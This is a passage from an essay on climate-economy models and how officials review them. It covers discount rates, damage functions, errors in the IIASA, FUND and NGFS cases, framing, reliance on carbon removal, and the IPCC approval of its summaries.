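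Nordhaus acknowledged much of this in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (2011), where he called knowledge of climate damages "very meager" and said that estimates couldn't reliably include species extinction or tipping points. The damage function also contains explicit value judgements, because someone has to put a price on deaths and lost ecosystems to include them. Some philosophers have long argued that choosing the function's exponent involves values too, although the exponent looks purely factual by comparison.

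### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner set out the basic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

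Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended this from the final conclusion to the choices made along the way. One of her examples was the reading of slides of rat liver in research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, and one who counts them as harmless makes it more likely that people get hurt. Eric Winsberg applied the argument to climate models. For the damage exponent, it runs as follows:

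1. The modeller must choose. The evidence doesn't fix the exponent, and the program won't run without one.
2. The choice trades one error against another. If the curve is too steep, society spends money on emission cuts that would have done more good elsewhere. If it is too flat, later generations suffer losses that cheap early cuts would have prevented.
3. How much of one error to risk in order to avoid the other depends on how bad each would be, and that is a value judgement.

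So the modeller makes a value judgement even when she is only trying to get the facts right.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. A modeller might pick the square because it is simple or because everybody else uses it, without thinking about the two errors. It's then hard to say that she made a value judgement. But her choice still favours one error over the other, and nobody has considered whether that is acceptable, which is worse from the reviewer's point of view.

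Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting any, and leave the decision maker to weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability means accepting a claim about the probability. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) proposes that scientists avoid this problem by hedging their findings until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a wide range or a conditional statement. "If damage rises with the square of temperature and δ is 1.5%, the model recommends this tax" is true of the model, whatever one's values.

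Setting value judgements as model parameters seems to me the right answer for a handful of choices. It suits the reviewer, who can read a table with three discount rates and two damage curves and pick the row that matches her own view. But a large model contains thousands of choices, and even twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations. Winsberg argues that many people made these choices over many years, so nobody can now list them all, and any probabilities the model produces already depend on them.

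Random sampling can miss the worst combinations of parameters. The model Stern used draws its uncertain parameters at random, 19 of them independently. Stanton and colleagues calculate that all 19 would fall in their worst fifth, on average, once in about 20 trillion runs. The standard analysis used 1,000 runs. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, adds that the modeller has to invent the probability distributions, and that distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different results.

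Choices can interact, so it may not be enough to vary them one at a time and report the few that matter. Suppose that spending $30 today would prevent six degrees of warming a century from now, in a year when the economy will produce $1,000. Counting only that year, the loss prevented is $85 if damage grows with the square of warming and $170 if it grows with the rescaled cube.

| | Damage rises with the square | Damage rises with the cube |
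|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 5.5% | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Discount rate 1.4% | $21 | $42 |

These are the benefits in today's money. An analyst who starts at the top left finds that the spending isn't worth $30. Changing only the exponent or only the discount rate doesn't alter that finding, so she would report it as robust, although changing both reverses it.

Conditional reporting therefore works for choices that someone has identified and tested together. For the rest, the reviewer relies on the judgement of the modeller, and often of modellers who worked on the program long before.

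### Tools or screens

In the title of a 1997 paper, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked whether integrated assessment was a transparent, rational tool for making policy or an "opaque screen hiding value-laden assumptions". He was not against the models. According to a later IPCC summary of his view, models that combine many parts from different disciplines are especially easy to misinterpret, so their builders should test them and record the value-laden assumptions as openly as possible. Involving decision makers and other citizens early would also help.

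Pindyck went much further in 2013 and called IAMs "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that the discount rate is arbitrary, that the damage function has no foundation in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about a climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason for strict policy. He also argued that modellers can choose so many inputs that they can get almost any result they want. His 2015 paper added that the models give such results a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, and didn't conclude that governments should wait. He proposed that experts estimate directly how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost.

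Nordhaus defends modelling mainly by arguing that the parts of the problem affect one another, so somebody has to combine them. An expert who estimates the right carbon tax without a model must combine them in her head, where nobody can inspect the reasoning. Pindyck answers that the equations are only the modeller's own opinion, and that a simple, openly stated opinion misleads people less.

Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, distinguishes highly aggregated models such as DICE from detailed process models. Pindyck's criticism of damage functions largely does not apply to the process models, but his criticism of discounting does, since the four cost-minimising models that Stanton and colleagues reviewed all used a discount rate of 5%.

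Pindyck is persuasive about the single number, because an official who receives "$20 a tonne" cannot see that a different view of future generations would have multiplied it several times over. He is less persuasive about the models themselves, because critics have shown how much the inputs matter largely by running the models with other inputs. Bistline and colleagues credit Nordhaus with making this possible by posting his model openly with extensive documentation. His critics could then change his assumptions and publish the results, which they couldn't have done with an expert's hunch.

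### Disclosed and understood

Publishing a parameter doesn't ensure that the reviewer knows she has a choice. Bistline and colleagues argue that open code, data and equations are not enough, because a reader may see a value-laden assumption without realising that it is controversial. Stanton and colleagues found that many model descriptions omitted both the discount rate and the method behind it.

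Negishi weights are a good example. When model documentation mentions them at all, it often describes them as equalising the "shadow price of capital". That is accurate, and an economist could work out what it implies. Bistline and colleagues recommend saying that the weights can lead a model to assign less value to lives lost in poorer nations than to lives lost in richer ones. A minister would learn more from this description because, unlike the first, it gives her something she might object to.

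The discount rate has received more scrutiny. Economists, philosophers and natural scientists have argued about it for decades, and analysts now routinely show results at several rates. Even so, Bistline and colleagues note that the modellers behind the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming published their scenarios in a public database without testing other discounting assumptions, even though these could have changed the timing of emission cuts in the scenarios.

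One way to check whether a reviewer understands a parameter is to ask her which way changing it would move the recommendation, and who would gain or lose. An official who has seen "δ = 0.015" in an annex probably can't answer. If her staff tell her that the model counts the welfare of people a century from now at 23% of ours, she can say whether she agrees, and ask for another run if she doesn't.

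## Errors that approval did not catch

Settings that no reviewer examines can also be mistakes. Each of the following three models had a serious flaw, and governments, regulators or central banks accepted its results before anyone publicly pointed out the flaw. In all three cases, the person who pointed it out had no part in approving the results.

### The IIASA energy study

After the oil shock of 1973, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, began a study of the world's energy supply. The study took more than seven years, over 225 person-years of work and a research budget of about $6.5 million. Its final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), set out a High and a Low scenario up to 2030. Wolf Häfele, who directed the study, presented what he called robust conclusions from these scenarios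 in lectures and in journals such as *Science*. In both scenarios, nuclear power supplied about 23% of the world's energy in 2030, with a large part played by fast breeders, reactors that produce more nuclear fuel than they consume.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work on the study's models. He stopped when parts of them began to trouble him, and later published *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983). He calculated that the study's nuclear conclusion required the world to finish a large reactor every four to six days for fifty years.

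Keepin's first method was to predict the supply model's outputs from its inputs, using only a hand calculator. The model, an early version of MESSAGE, calculated the cheapest way to meet a given demand within limits that the modellers had set. Keepin assumed that each region would use its cheapest fuel as fast as the limits allowed and then move on to the next cheapest. For the region containing Western Europe and Japan, the modellers had capped yearly coal extraction at 550 gigawatt-years in 1980, 600 in 1985, 650 in 1990 and so on, up to 1,000. In the High scenario, the model's figures for coal extraction matched these caps. Its results for oil, gas and uranium were also almost exactly as he had predicted. His electricity prediction matched the model until about 2010 and differed slightly after that.

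The study's best-known diagram showed three models feeding results to each other in a loop until the results agreed. Keepin found that the last link in the loop existed only "in theory", and that people had made most of the important adjustments by hand between runs. Officials who took the scenarios for the result of a long calculation were mostly seeing the modellers' own estimates, some of which the full report called "guesstimates".

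Keepin's second method was to change uncertain costs slightly. The program took the cheapest option, even if it saved only a dollar. The modellers had assumed that a kilowatt-year of electricity would cost $136 from an ordinary reactor, $143 from a breeder and a little over $150 from coal. In the High scenario for Western Europe and Japan, the cheap uranium ran out in 2005, which added $10 to the cost of the ordinary reactor. The breeder was then $3 cheaper, or about 2%, and the program built breeders as fast as the limits allowed. Nobody could know costs 25 years ahead to within 2%. By 1982 the real costs of coal and nuclear electricity were already more than double the assumed levels.

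He then recalculated the Low scenario for the United States and Canada with nuclear power costing 16% more and the ceiling on coal 7% higher. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero, and coal's rose from 8% to 85%.

### What the insiders said

In a rebuttal that reused Keepin's title, Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner (1984) made Keepin's two changes in the actual program, which took about five minutes. In the results, nuclear power shrank but did not disappear. Häfele and Rogner also found that the 7% referred to all the coal extracted over fifty years. Keepin had raised the ceiling for 2030 itself by almost 40%.

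The table gives the shares of North American electricity in 2030. The last row is calculated from the output figures in the rebuttal.

| | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Original Low scenario | 8% | 77% |
| Keepin's calculation | 85% | 0% |
| Häfele and Rogner's rerun | about 60% | about 25% |

Keepin overstated the effect, and his "7%" was misleading, but the rerun supports his main point. In the rerun, nuclear output fell by two-thirds and breeder output by nearly 90%, mostly because of a modest change in costs.

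Häfele and Rogner also argued that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep a mass of estimates consistent across seven regions. They knew that this kind of program switches from one solution to another on the slightest cost advantage. The hard part, they said, was setting the limits, which took years of work with specialists. After that, anybody could reproduce the answer. "There is nothing easier than a solved problem," they wrote. They expected ordinary reactors to run short of uranium soon after 2030 anyway, so they considered the breeder's small cost advantage meaningful.

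This is a reasonable defence of the study, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the computer runs supported the conclusions. If the conclusions rested on the specialists' estimates, readers needed the reasons for those estimates, and Keepin found very few in the report.

IIASA researchers had also seen the instability years earlier. In 1975 they reported that a technology's share of supply in a forerunner of the model could vary from 0% to over 70% as its costs changed. The final report didn't cite this work. Its one test of generating costs doubled all of them at once, which kept the technologies in the same order of cost and so couldn't reveal the problem.

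Brian Wynne, who led another project at IIASA, describes a different reaction in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983). Colleagues treated Keepin as a bright but naive young idealist who had discovered what everybody in the field already knew. Wynne himself at first thought the finding only mildly interesting. He then checked what the study had published about its models and what other experts believed about them, and both flatly contradicted the idea that everybody knew. A US congressman had praised the study as an "elegant and coherent system solution", and several major analyses of energy and climate had adopted it as their frame of reference.

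If the insiders did know that the models added little, the approval looks worse, because the insiders had no need of the models and nobody had told the officials and readers who relied on them.

### FUND's farm formula

Of the three models behind the 2010 US social cost of carbon, FUND gave by far the lowest values. Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz modified its code to show each kind of damage separately. They reported in *Climate damages in the FUND model* (2012) that the low value came in large part from the farming benefits the model projected from warming, and that one of its farming formulas could divide by zero.

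The formula assumes that farming does best at some particular amount of warming, which we can call B. The effect of warming follows a curve that starts at zero, turns at B and passes through an estimated effect, A, at 3.2 degrees. Only one curve of the form aT² + bT does all this, and its first coefficient is

a = A / (10.24 − 6.4B)

If B is 1.6, the denominator is zero. This is because a curve that starts at zero and turns at 1.6 degrees must be back at zero at 3.2, so it can't pass through A.

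FUND's developers treated B as uncertain, so each of the thousands of runs drew a new value from a bell curve. A draw of exactly 1.6 is unlikely enough to ignore, but a draw close to 1.6 produces an absurdly large result. At five degrees of warming, the formula gives an effect of about 142 times A when B is 1.59, and about 139 times A in the opposite direction when B is 1.61. A difference of 0.02 degrees in B therefore turns a huge gain into a huge loss, and the average includes whichever result the run produces.

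Richard Tol, the economist who created FUND, rejected the criticism, and he and his co-developer David Anthoff published a comment on it in the same journal. But when the US working group updated its figures in 2013, it used a newer version of FUND that drew the coefficients directly, without the division. The group acknowledged in its technical document that the old formula could produce extreme results as the denominator approached zero, and said the change's net effect on the social cost of carbon was difficult to predict. The official method had therefore contained a real flaw for about three years, though how much it mattered is unclear.

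### Uzbekistan and the central banks

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used economic data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate that climate change would leave world income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been, almost regardless of emissions in the meantime.

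The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks and regulators use to test how climate change could affect them. Less than seven months after the *Nature* paper was published, the NGFS built the paper's damage estimates into the fifth version of its scenarios, Phase V. NGFS (2024) explained that the earlier damage function covered only average temperature, while the new one included temperature swings and rainfall and allowed the effects of a shock to persist. Projected losses rose to 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100, about three times the earlier estimates, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*.

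*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, sixteen months after the paper. In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. With high emissions, the original method projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, which fell to 23% when Uzbekistan was excluded. The other critique concerned treating neighbouring regions as independent evidence. These regions often share the same weather and economic shocks, so treating them as independent makes an estimate look more certain than it is.

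The NGFS told users in a notice on its website that the researchers had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", and that the new version still had to go through peer review. That description was fair for the central estimate, which fell from 19% to about 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. The journal had judged the problems too serious for a correction, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, which also argued that climate change remains a threat despite the dispute over the figure.

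NGFS (2025) responded the same day. It asked users to be aware of the retraction when they applied Phase V, but it did not withdraw the affected results. It promised a new method in the next scenarios, planned for the end of 2026, and said an independent scientific committee would advise on those scenarios. *A huge retraction, the usual playbook, and reason for optimism*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, argued that the only proper response was to ignore the affected results.

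The network's statement also disclaimed liability for any use of the scenarios and said banks remain responsible for managing their own risks. A bank could still rely on the network, and the network on the journal's referees, without any of them checking what happened when one country was left out. The people closest to the estimates weren't independent of them. PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system* notes that Potsdam scientists had also worked on the Phase V scenarios, though this doesn't show that they picked their colleagues' paper.

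### Size, tests and access

Each result gained authority from its scale. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries had worked on the IIASA study, and Häfele told readers of *Science* that the project had tried to include as many views as possible and to be as objective as possible. The *Nature* paper covered 1,600 regions, and the network that adopted it has 147 member banks and supervisors. The US government averaged three models, partly to protect against the faults of any one of them. But this scale had little to do with the part that failed. The IIASA scientists didn't all check the cost of breeders. Many had nothing to do with the scenarios, and Keepin reports that some strongly disagreed with how the energy group had made them. Adding regions to a dataset also doesn't protect a result from one country with extreme values if the method gives those values a lot of influence.

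The missing tests would have taken little work compared with the projects. Rerunning the IIASA model with different costs took five minutes. A plot of FUND's farm effect against B would have shown a spike near B = 1.6. Leaving out one country at a time is a routine check in this kind of statistical study. The developers had run other tests in all three cases, so a reviewer who asked only whether there had been a sensitivity analysis would have been told yes. She would have had to ask which change would most damage the conclusion and whether anyone had tried it.

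Most users had no practical way to run the models themselves. The IIASA study's users had no access at first. Dennis Meadows, who criticised the models in 1981, hadn't been able to see the detailed documentation, and Keepin worked from computer printouts he could get because he was at the institute. FUND's code and the data behind the *Nature* paper were open, which is how critics found the flaws. Openness helped other researchers much more than the official or the bank, who were allowed to run the model but seldom had the skill or time.

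### Did the system correct itself?

One could read these cases as a success. Critics found and published the errors, the FUND developers rewrote their formula, and *Nature* withdrew the paper. An official can't recheck every model, and it may be sensible to leave that to researchers who compete to find one another's mistakes.

That is a good defence of science but a weak one of the approvals, because the corrections came after the results were in use. They also depended on luck, since Keepin had come to IIASA to simplify the models and nobody had asked him to audit them. We know of these three errors only because someone found them, so we can't use them to estimate how many similar ones remain undiscovered.

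Corrections also reach users slowly. Keepin (1984) published his critique, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, in an academic journal, but the High and Low scenarios were still in circulation eight years later, according to Schrattenholzer (1993), in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*. Schrattenholzer, who had been on the original team, found that the Low scenario had predicted total energy use well and that its figures for most fuels were still close to what forecasters expected in 1992. By the same standard, its nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times too high. These results fit Keepin's criticism, since he had taken the demand figures as given and attacked the choice of supply.

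IIASA cut the nuclear figure sharply in a revised scenario in 1983. But Schrattenholzer attributes the revision to events around 1980 that had changed what people expected, and he doesn't credit the critics.

### Whether any policy would have differed

An error in the advice matters less if the official would have done the same thing without it. The evidence so far suggests that the error had little effect on central banks. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists stress tests by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and others, all of which used earlier versions of the scenarios, without the Potsdam estimates. According to NGFS, the error did not affect results that leave out physical damage, such as those on the cost of moving away from fossil fuels. A bank that used Phase V to judge its losses from warming may well have got a misleading figure.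 Switching from the old damage study to the new one had roughly tripled the projected losses, while the researchers' own correction lowered their central estimate by about a tenth. The choice of study therefore affected the projections far more than the mistake did, and it deserved at least as much of a reviewer's attention.

Averaging FUND with two other models limited the effect of its error. If fixing the formula had raised FUND's value by $6 a tonne, the average would have risen by $2. In *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (2015), Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz looked at major US regulations since 2008 and found that putting a price on carbon generally didn't change whether the chosen policy looked better than doing nothing. On that evidence, an error in one farm formula probably changed few decisions, if any, though it would have been more likely to change the decision on a rule aimed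 mainly at carbon.

The IIASA study is the hardest to judge. Several governments were paying for breeder reactors well before 1981, and France was already building a full-size one, so the report can't have started those programmes, though it may have helped keep them respectable. Keepin doesn't name a reactor that anyone approved because of the scenarios.

In 1966 a West German study claimed that breeder reactors had a clear cost advantage over ordinary ones, and the government used it to justify spending 96 million marks on two prototypes. Later research found that some of the study's inputs had been tuned to favour the breeder.

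## How the choice of options and wording steers a decision

A recommendation with no mistakes can still settle a decision before the reviewer reads it. The adviser may leave out an option, or describe the options in words that favour one of them. Slanted wording is easier for the reviewer to correct. If the adviser writes that a vaccine programme will save 200 of the 600 people at risk, she can work out that 400 will die and ask herself whether she still likes the programme. But she can't learn from the memo about a better programme that the adviser left out.

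### The same outcomes in different words

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a problem about a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

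A second group, of 155 people, read descriptions of the programmes in terms of deaths instead. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although 72% of the other group had preferred it.

Some critics reply that "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, so the two versions aren't quite equivalent. That matters for the theory of rational choice but not much for an official, who reads memos with the same ambiguity. If she would approve a programme when the memo describes it in lives saved but reject it when the memo describes it in deaths, then whoever worded the memo made the choice.

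Climate scenarios have a related problem. Anderson and Peters (2016) pointed out in *Science* that modellers usually report net emissions, meaning emissions minus what people remove from the air. A world that emits 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and removes 15 billion therefore looks the same on a chart of net emissions as a world that emits nothing. This is worse than a framing effect, because nobody can recover the two amounts from their difference.

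### Why the cheapest plan removes carbon late

The removal in these scenarios comes mostly from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow trees or crops, which absorb carbon dioxide. A power station burns them, captures the carbon dioxide and sends it underground. If every step works, the process produces energy and leaves less carbon dioxide in the air than before.

The target in a process model is often a carbon budget, the total that the world may emit by 2100 after subtracting removals. Under such a budget, emitting a tonne today and removing a tonne in 50 years counts the same as never emitting it, so the program only has to compare the costs. If removal will cost $200 a tonne in 50 years, it costs about $17 in today's money at a discount rate of 5% and about $74 at 2%. If avoiding the tonne today would cost $50, the cheapest plan is to emit now and remove later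 at 5% but to cut emissions now at 2%, even though the technology and its price are the same.

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured this effect in WITCH, a full process model. They set up 168 runs, one for each combination of seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates and three assumptions about which removal technologies would exist. The table gives their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, assuming both BECCS and machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air are available.

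| | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |

An overshoot of 46% means that the world emits 1,460 billion tonnes and then removes 460 billion, which is more than eleven years of emissions at the 2016 rate. In the last row, the 5% plan has to reach net zero seven years earlier because it starts more slowly and has more to remove. A hurried reader could mistake the earlier date for greater ambition.

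Process models generally use discount rates of 5% to 6%. Emmerling and colleagues argue for lower ones, and note that researchers hardly discuss the choice of rate when they turn a temperature target into a path of emission cuts. An official who has set the target may therefore think she has dealt with the moral question, even though the discount rate determines how much of the cutting is left to her successors.

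### What the scenarios offered

The IPCC's fifth assessment (2013–2014) collected the available scenarios in one database. In *Betting on negative emissions*, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014) counted 116 that were consistent with keeping warming below two degrees. Of these, 101 needed net negative emissions in the second half of the century, meaning the world would remove more than it emitted. Some runs removed 1,000 billion tonnes or more through BECCS, which nearly doubled the amount the world could emit.

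The database held whatever runs modelling teams had submitted, and many came from the same few models, so 101 out of 116 doesn't mean there is an 87% chance that the world needs removal on this scale. Anderson and Peters found 76 scenarios with enough data to estimate a budget for a likely chance of staying below two degrees, and these came from only five models. According to the IPCC's summary, many models couldn't reach the lowest concentrations if BECCS was scarce. Those failed runs also distort the share, because a run with no solution leaves no scenario to count.

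But it was possible to compute plans without removal technologies. Only four of Emmerling and colleagues' 168 runs had no solution, though carbon prices generally had to be higher when removal was unavailable. Fuss and colleagues also report that such plans cost substantially more. A government might still prefer to pay more than depend on an unproven technology, but it can choose such a plan only if it is shown one.

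Anderson and Peters called removal on this scale "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". In 2016 the world had one large demonstration plant for BECCS, while the scenarios typically used one to two times the area of India to grow its fuel. If the technology failed, the harm would fall mostly on poor communities that had emitted little. Anderson and Peters supported research on removal, but wanted governments to plan emission cuts as though it would never work at scale.

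Modellers usually reply that a scenario explores a possibility without recommending it. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the IPCC's group on mitigation, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who decide which path to follow. One lead author said the scenarios were meant to help people evaluate options, without judging whether they were feasible. The summary itself states that the report does not recommend any particular option.

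This is a fair account of what the modellers intended, but the options offered can influence a choice regardless of intent. According to the summary for governments, global emissions fall by 40% to 70% between 2010 and 2050 in scenarios with a good chance of staying below two degrees. Most of those scenarios depend on large removals after 2050, and without them, staying below two degrees might require much deeper cuts before then. A minister who takes 40% as her target therefore accepts the removals too, even if she thinks she has chosen only how fast to cut and has never heard of BECCS. Anderson and Peters thought this ignorance was common among policymakers and shared by many academics.

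It is harder to show that the scenarios led governments to cut emissions less. Klaus Lackner and colleagues objected that there was no evidence for this in a letter to *Science*, reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). Countries that hope others will cut emissions already have enough reason to delay. Anderson and Peters replied that two-degree scenarios without BECCS burn much less fossil fuel. That is good evidence about the models, but it doesn't show what any government would have done with different scenarios.

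### Later scenarios

Some of the reliance on carbon removal came from how modellers wrote the target. If the limit applies only in 2100, the program can exceed it for decades and come back down. If it applies in every year, there is no reward for exceeding it. Johansson, Azar and colleagues compared the two in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* and found substantial net removal with a limit for 2100, but little with a temperature ceiling throughout the century. Other researchers proposed applying the carbon budget only up to the year of net zero, which has a similar effect.

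The IPCC also began to show alternatives side by side. Its 2018 report on 1.5 degrees presented four illustrative pathways, in which BECCS removed between zero and almost 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The pathway without BECCS relied on much lower energy demand and on planting forests. A minister who saw the four together could tell that BECCS was a choice. The 2022 report separated scenarios that reach 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot from those that first exceed it by a lot. These changes made carbon removal easier to see but did not make it rare. Even in the scenarios with little or no overshoot, BECCS removed between 30 and 780 billion tonnes.

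The current IPCC assessment runs until 2029 or 2030 (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*). In late 2025, governments had still not agreed when its reports would be finished (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*). Researchers have meanwhile proposed a wider range of scenarios. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) summarises a conference session where one speaker criticised the models for using carbon removal to delay emissions cuts, and another defended them as essential when modellers use them openly. The session's proposals included separate families of scenarios that put cost, ecosystems, resilience or equity first. A reviewer who saw all of these would at least know that minimising cost is one aim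 among several.

### How negotiators read a forecast

Climate negotiators may not react to a forecast as the forecasters expect. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

Each participant first estimated how likely it was that warming by 2100 would be below two degrees, between two and three, between three and four, or above four, if countries carried out their pledges. The interviewer then specified a path for emissions after 2030 and showed what 30 climate models projected for it. Participants saw one of three charts, assigned at random:

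- a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean
- the same box, with dots for the models that fell outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

They then gave a second set of probabilities, this time for the specified path.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% didn't change their estimates at all. The average distance between their estimates and the forecast shrank by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32 on the researchers' measure. The chart with all the dots brought people closer to the forecast than the other two did, except in their estimates for more than four degrees. Participants had rated the three charts as equally credible, so they probably wouldn't have guessed that the format made a difference. European business students who had prepared for a mock negotiation followed the forecast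 more closely, and the format had no significant effect on them.

The dots add information about how far the models agree, so the difference between the charts' effects is partly a response to that information, unlike the effect in the disease problem. Participants also reported beliefs rather than choosing a policy. Some may have doubted the emissions path, although the interviewers had asked them to take it as given.

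The negotiators' stubbornness makes them hard to steer, but it is evidence of substantive review only if it depends on how good the forecast is. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the forecast, so a negotiator who gave little weight to a sound one might have given just as little to a bad one.

### Approval line by line

The governments that approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers should be among the reviewers least likely to give only nominal approval, because they go through the text line by line and have to agree on each sentence. In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries spent six days in Berlin on the mitigation summary. *Politics of approval*, a book chapter on the procedure, notes that the final draft often arrives a day or even an hour before such a session. However, the delegates in Berlin had seen an earlier draft in December 2013, and several asked to restore its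 wording.

Delegates cut material from the draft summary rather than approving it as written. The authors had sorted countries into four income groups to show whose emissions were growing. Several developing countries objected that the groups came from the World Bank and would affect negotiations on the next climate treaty. The authors answered that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that the alternatives would hide how little the poorest countries emitted. A Belgian delegate reminded the meeting that the summary was meant to be "for, not by, policymakers". After three days without agreement, the meeting deleted every figure that used the groups, another figure on regions, the related text, and references to two chapters of the main report that discussed income.

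The section on international cooperation also lost much of its text. Robert Stavins, the economist mainly responsible for it, wrote in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had cut passages for conflicting with national negotiating positions, and that nobody had questioned the passages' scientific validity. Edenhofer defended the result, saying that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the science in the main report, according to Carbon Brief.

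Bolivia wanted the text to mention the limits and possible risks of carbon removal, and other delegates argued over whether to single out BECCS and forests. The final version says that scenarios with overshoot typically rely on both, that their availability and scale are uncertain, and that they carry risks. Japan objected to calling the scenarios "cost-effective", and the authors agreed to make clear that this meant cost-effective under idealised conditions.

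But the delegates could change only how the scenarios were described. The IPCC does no research, so nobody in Berlin could order a new model run. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation* explains that governments approve the summary but only "accept" the main report. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) records that twelve countries registered reservations about the main report, which was not open to negotiation.

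An exchange in Berlin shows how much this mattered. Four delegations asked about scenarios that keep greenhouse gases below the equivalent of 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the range that gives a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. The authors explained that only two studies had produced any, using models that didn't fit the database. The delegates were able to add a sentence saying that such scenarios existed. Twenty months later, in Paris, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, although the main set of scenarios contained almost no information about how to do it.

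The delegates in Berlin therefore scrutinized the categories, the warnings and much of the wording, and they would have raised different objections if the draft had differed on any of these. Their review didn't necessarily make the summary more accurate, because many of them judged it by their countries' negotiating positions, which is why the income figures were cut. Defenders of the procedure reply that governments later treat the text as their own, and so can't easily dispute it when they negotiate. This is a real benefit, though achieving it probably required the cuts.

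The delegates' review of the discount rate was probably nominal. If the modellers had used 2% instead of 5%, the delegates would have received scenarios with faster early cuts and much less removal. They would no doubt have argued over the new numbers, as they did over the 40% to 70%, but they could not have seen from the text that a choice about future generations had produced the difference. Expert reviewers had checked the chapters before the meeting, and a delegate can reasonably rely on them for the science, but those reviewers had no mandate to decide how much of the burden to leave to later generations.

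Governments had more influence over the options when they acted earlier. They approve the outline of each IPCC report before the authors start writing. In Paris they asked the IPCC for the report on 1.5 degrees, and modelling teams then produced the scenarios that the Berlin delegates had found missing.

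## Officials who shaped the models

When governments asked for scenarios that kept warming to 1.5 degrees, they were telling the modellers what to work on. Officials often go further by choosing the model and setting some of its inputs, and sometimes they know which policy it is meant to support before anyone runs it. Kaufman and Bataille (2025), in *Avoiding misuses of energy-economic modelling in climate policymaking*, observe that policymakers use models partly to justify strategies they already prefer, and that few incentives encourage caution. A colleague once told Pindyck, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces." If officials usually shape models in these ways, policy made by models is rare, because most of what reaches the reviewer is her own side's work.

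An official directs a model when she chooses inputs that are hers to choose, such as whose losses to count, for reasons she would stand by whatever the result. She tunes it when she starts from the number she wants and adjusts the inputs until the model produces it. The decision is hers in both cases, but only a directed model can produce a number she didn't pick in advance, so only its results give other people some reason to accept or reject the policy. A useful test is whether she would have kept the same inputs if they had pushed the result the other way.

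### The US social cost of carbon to 2016

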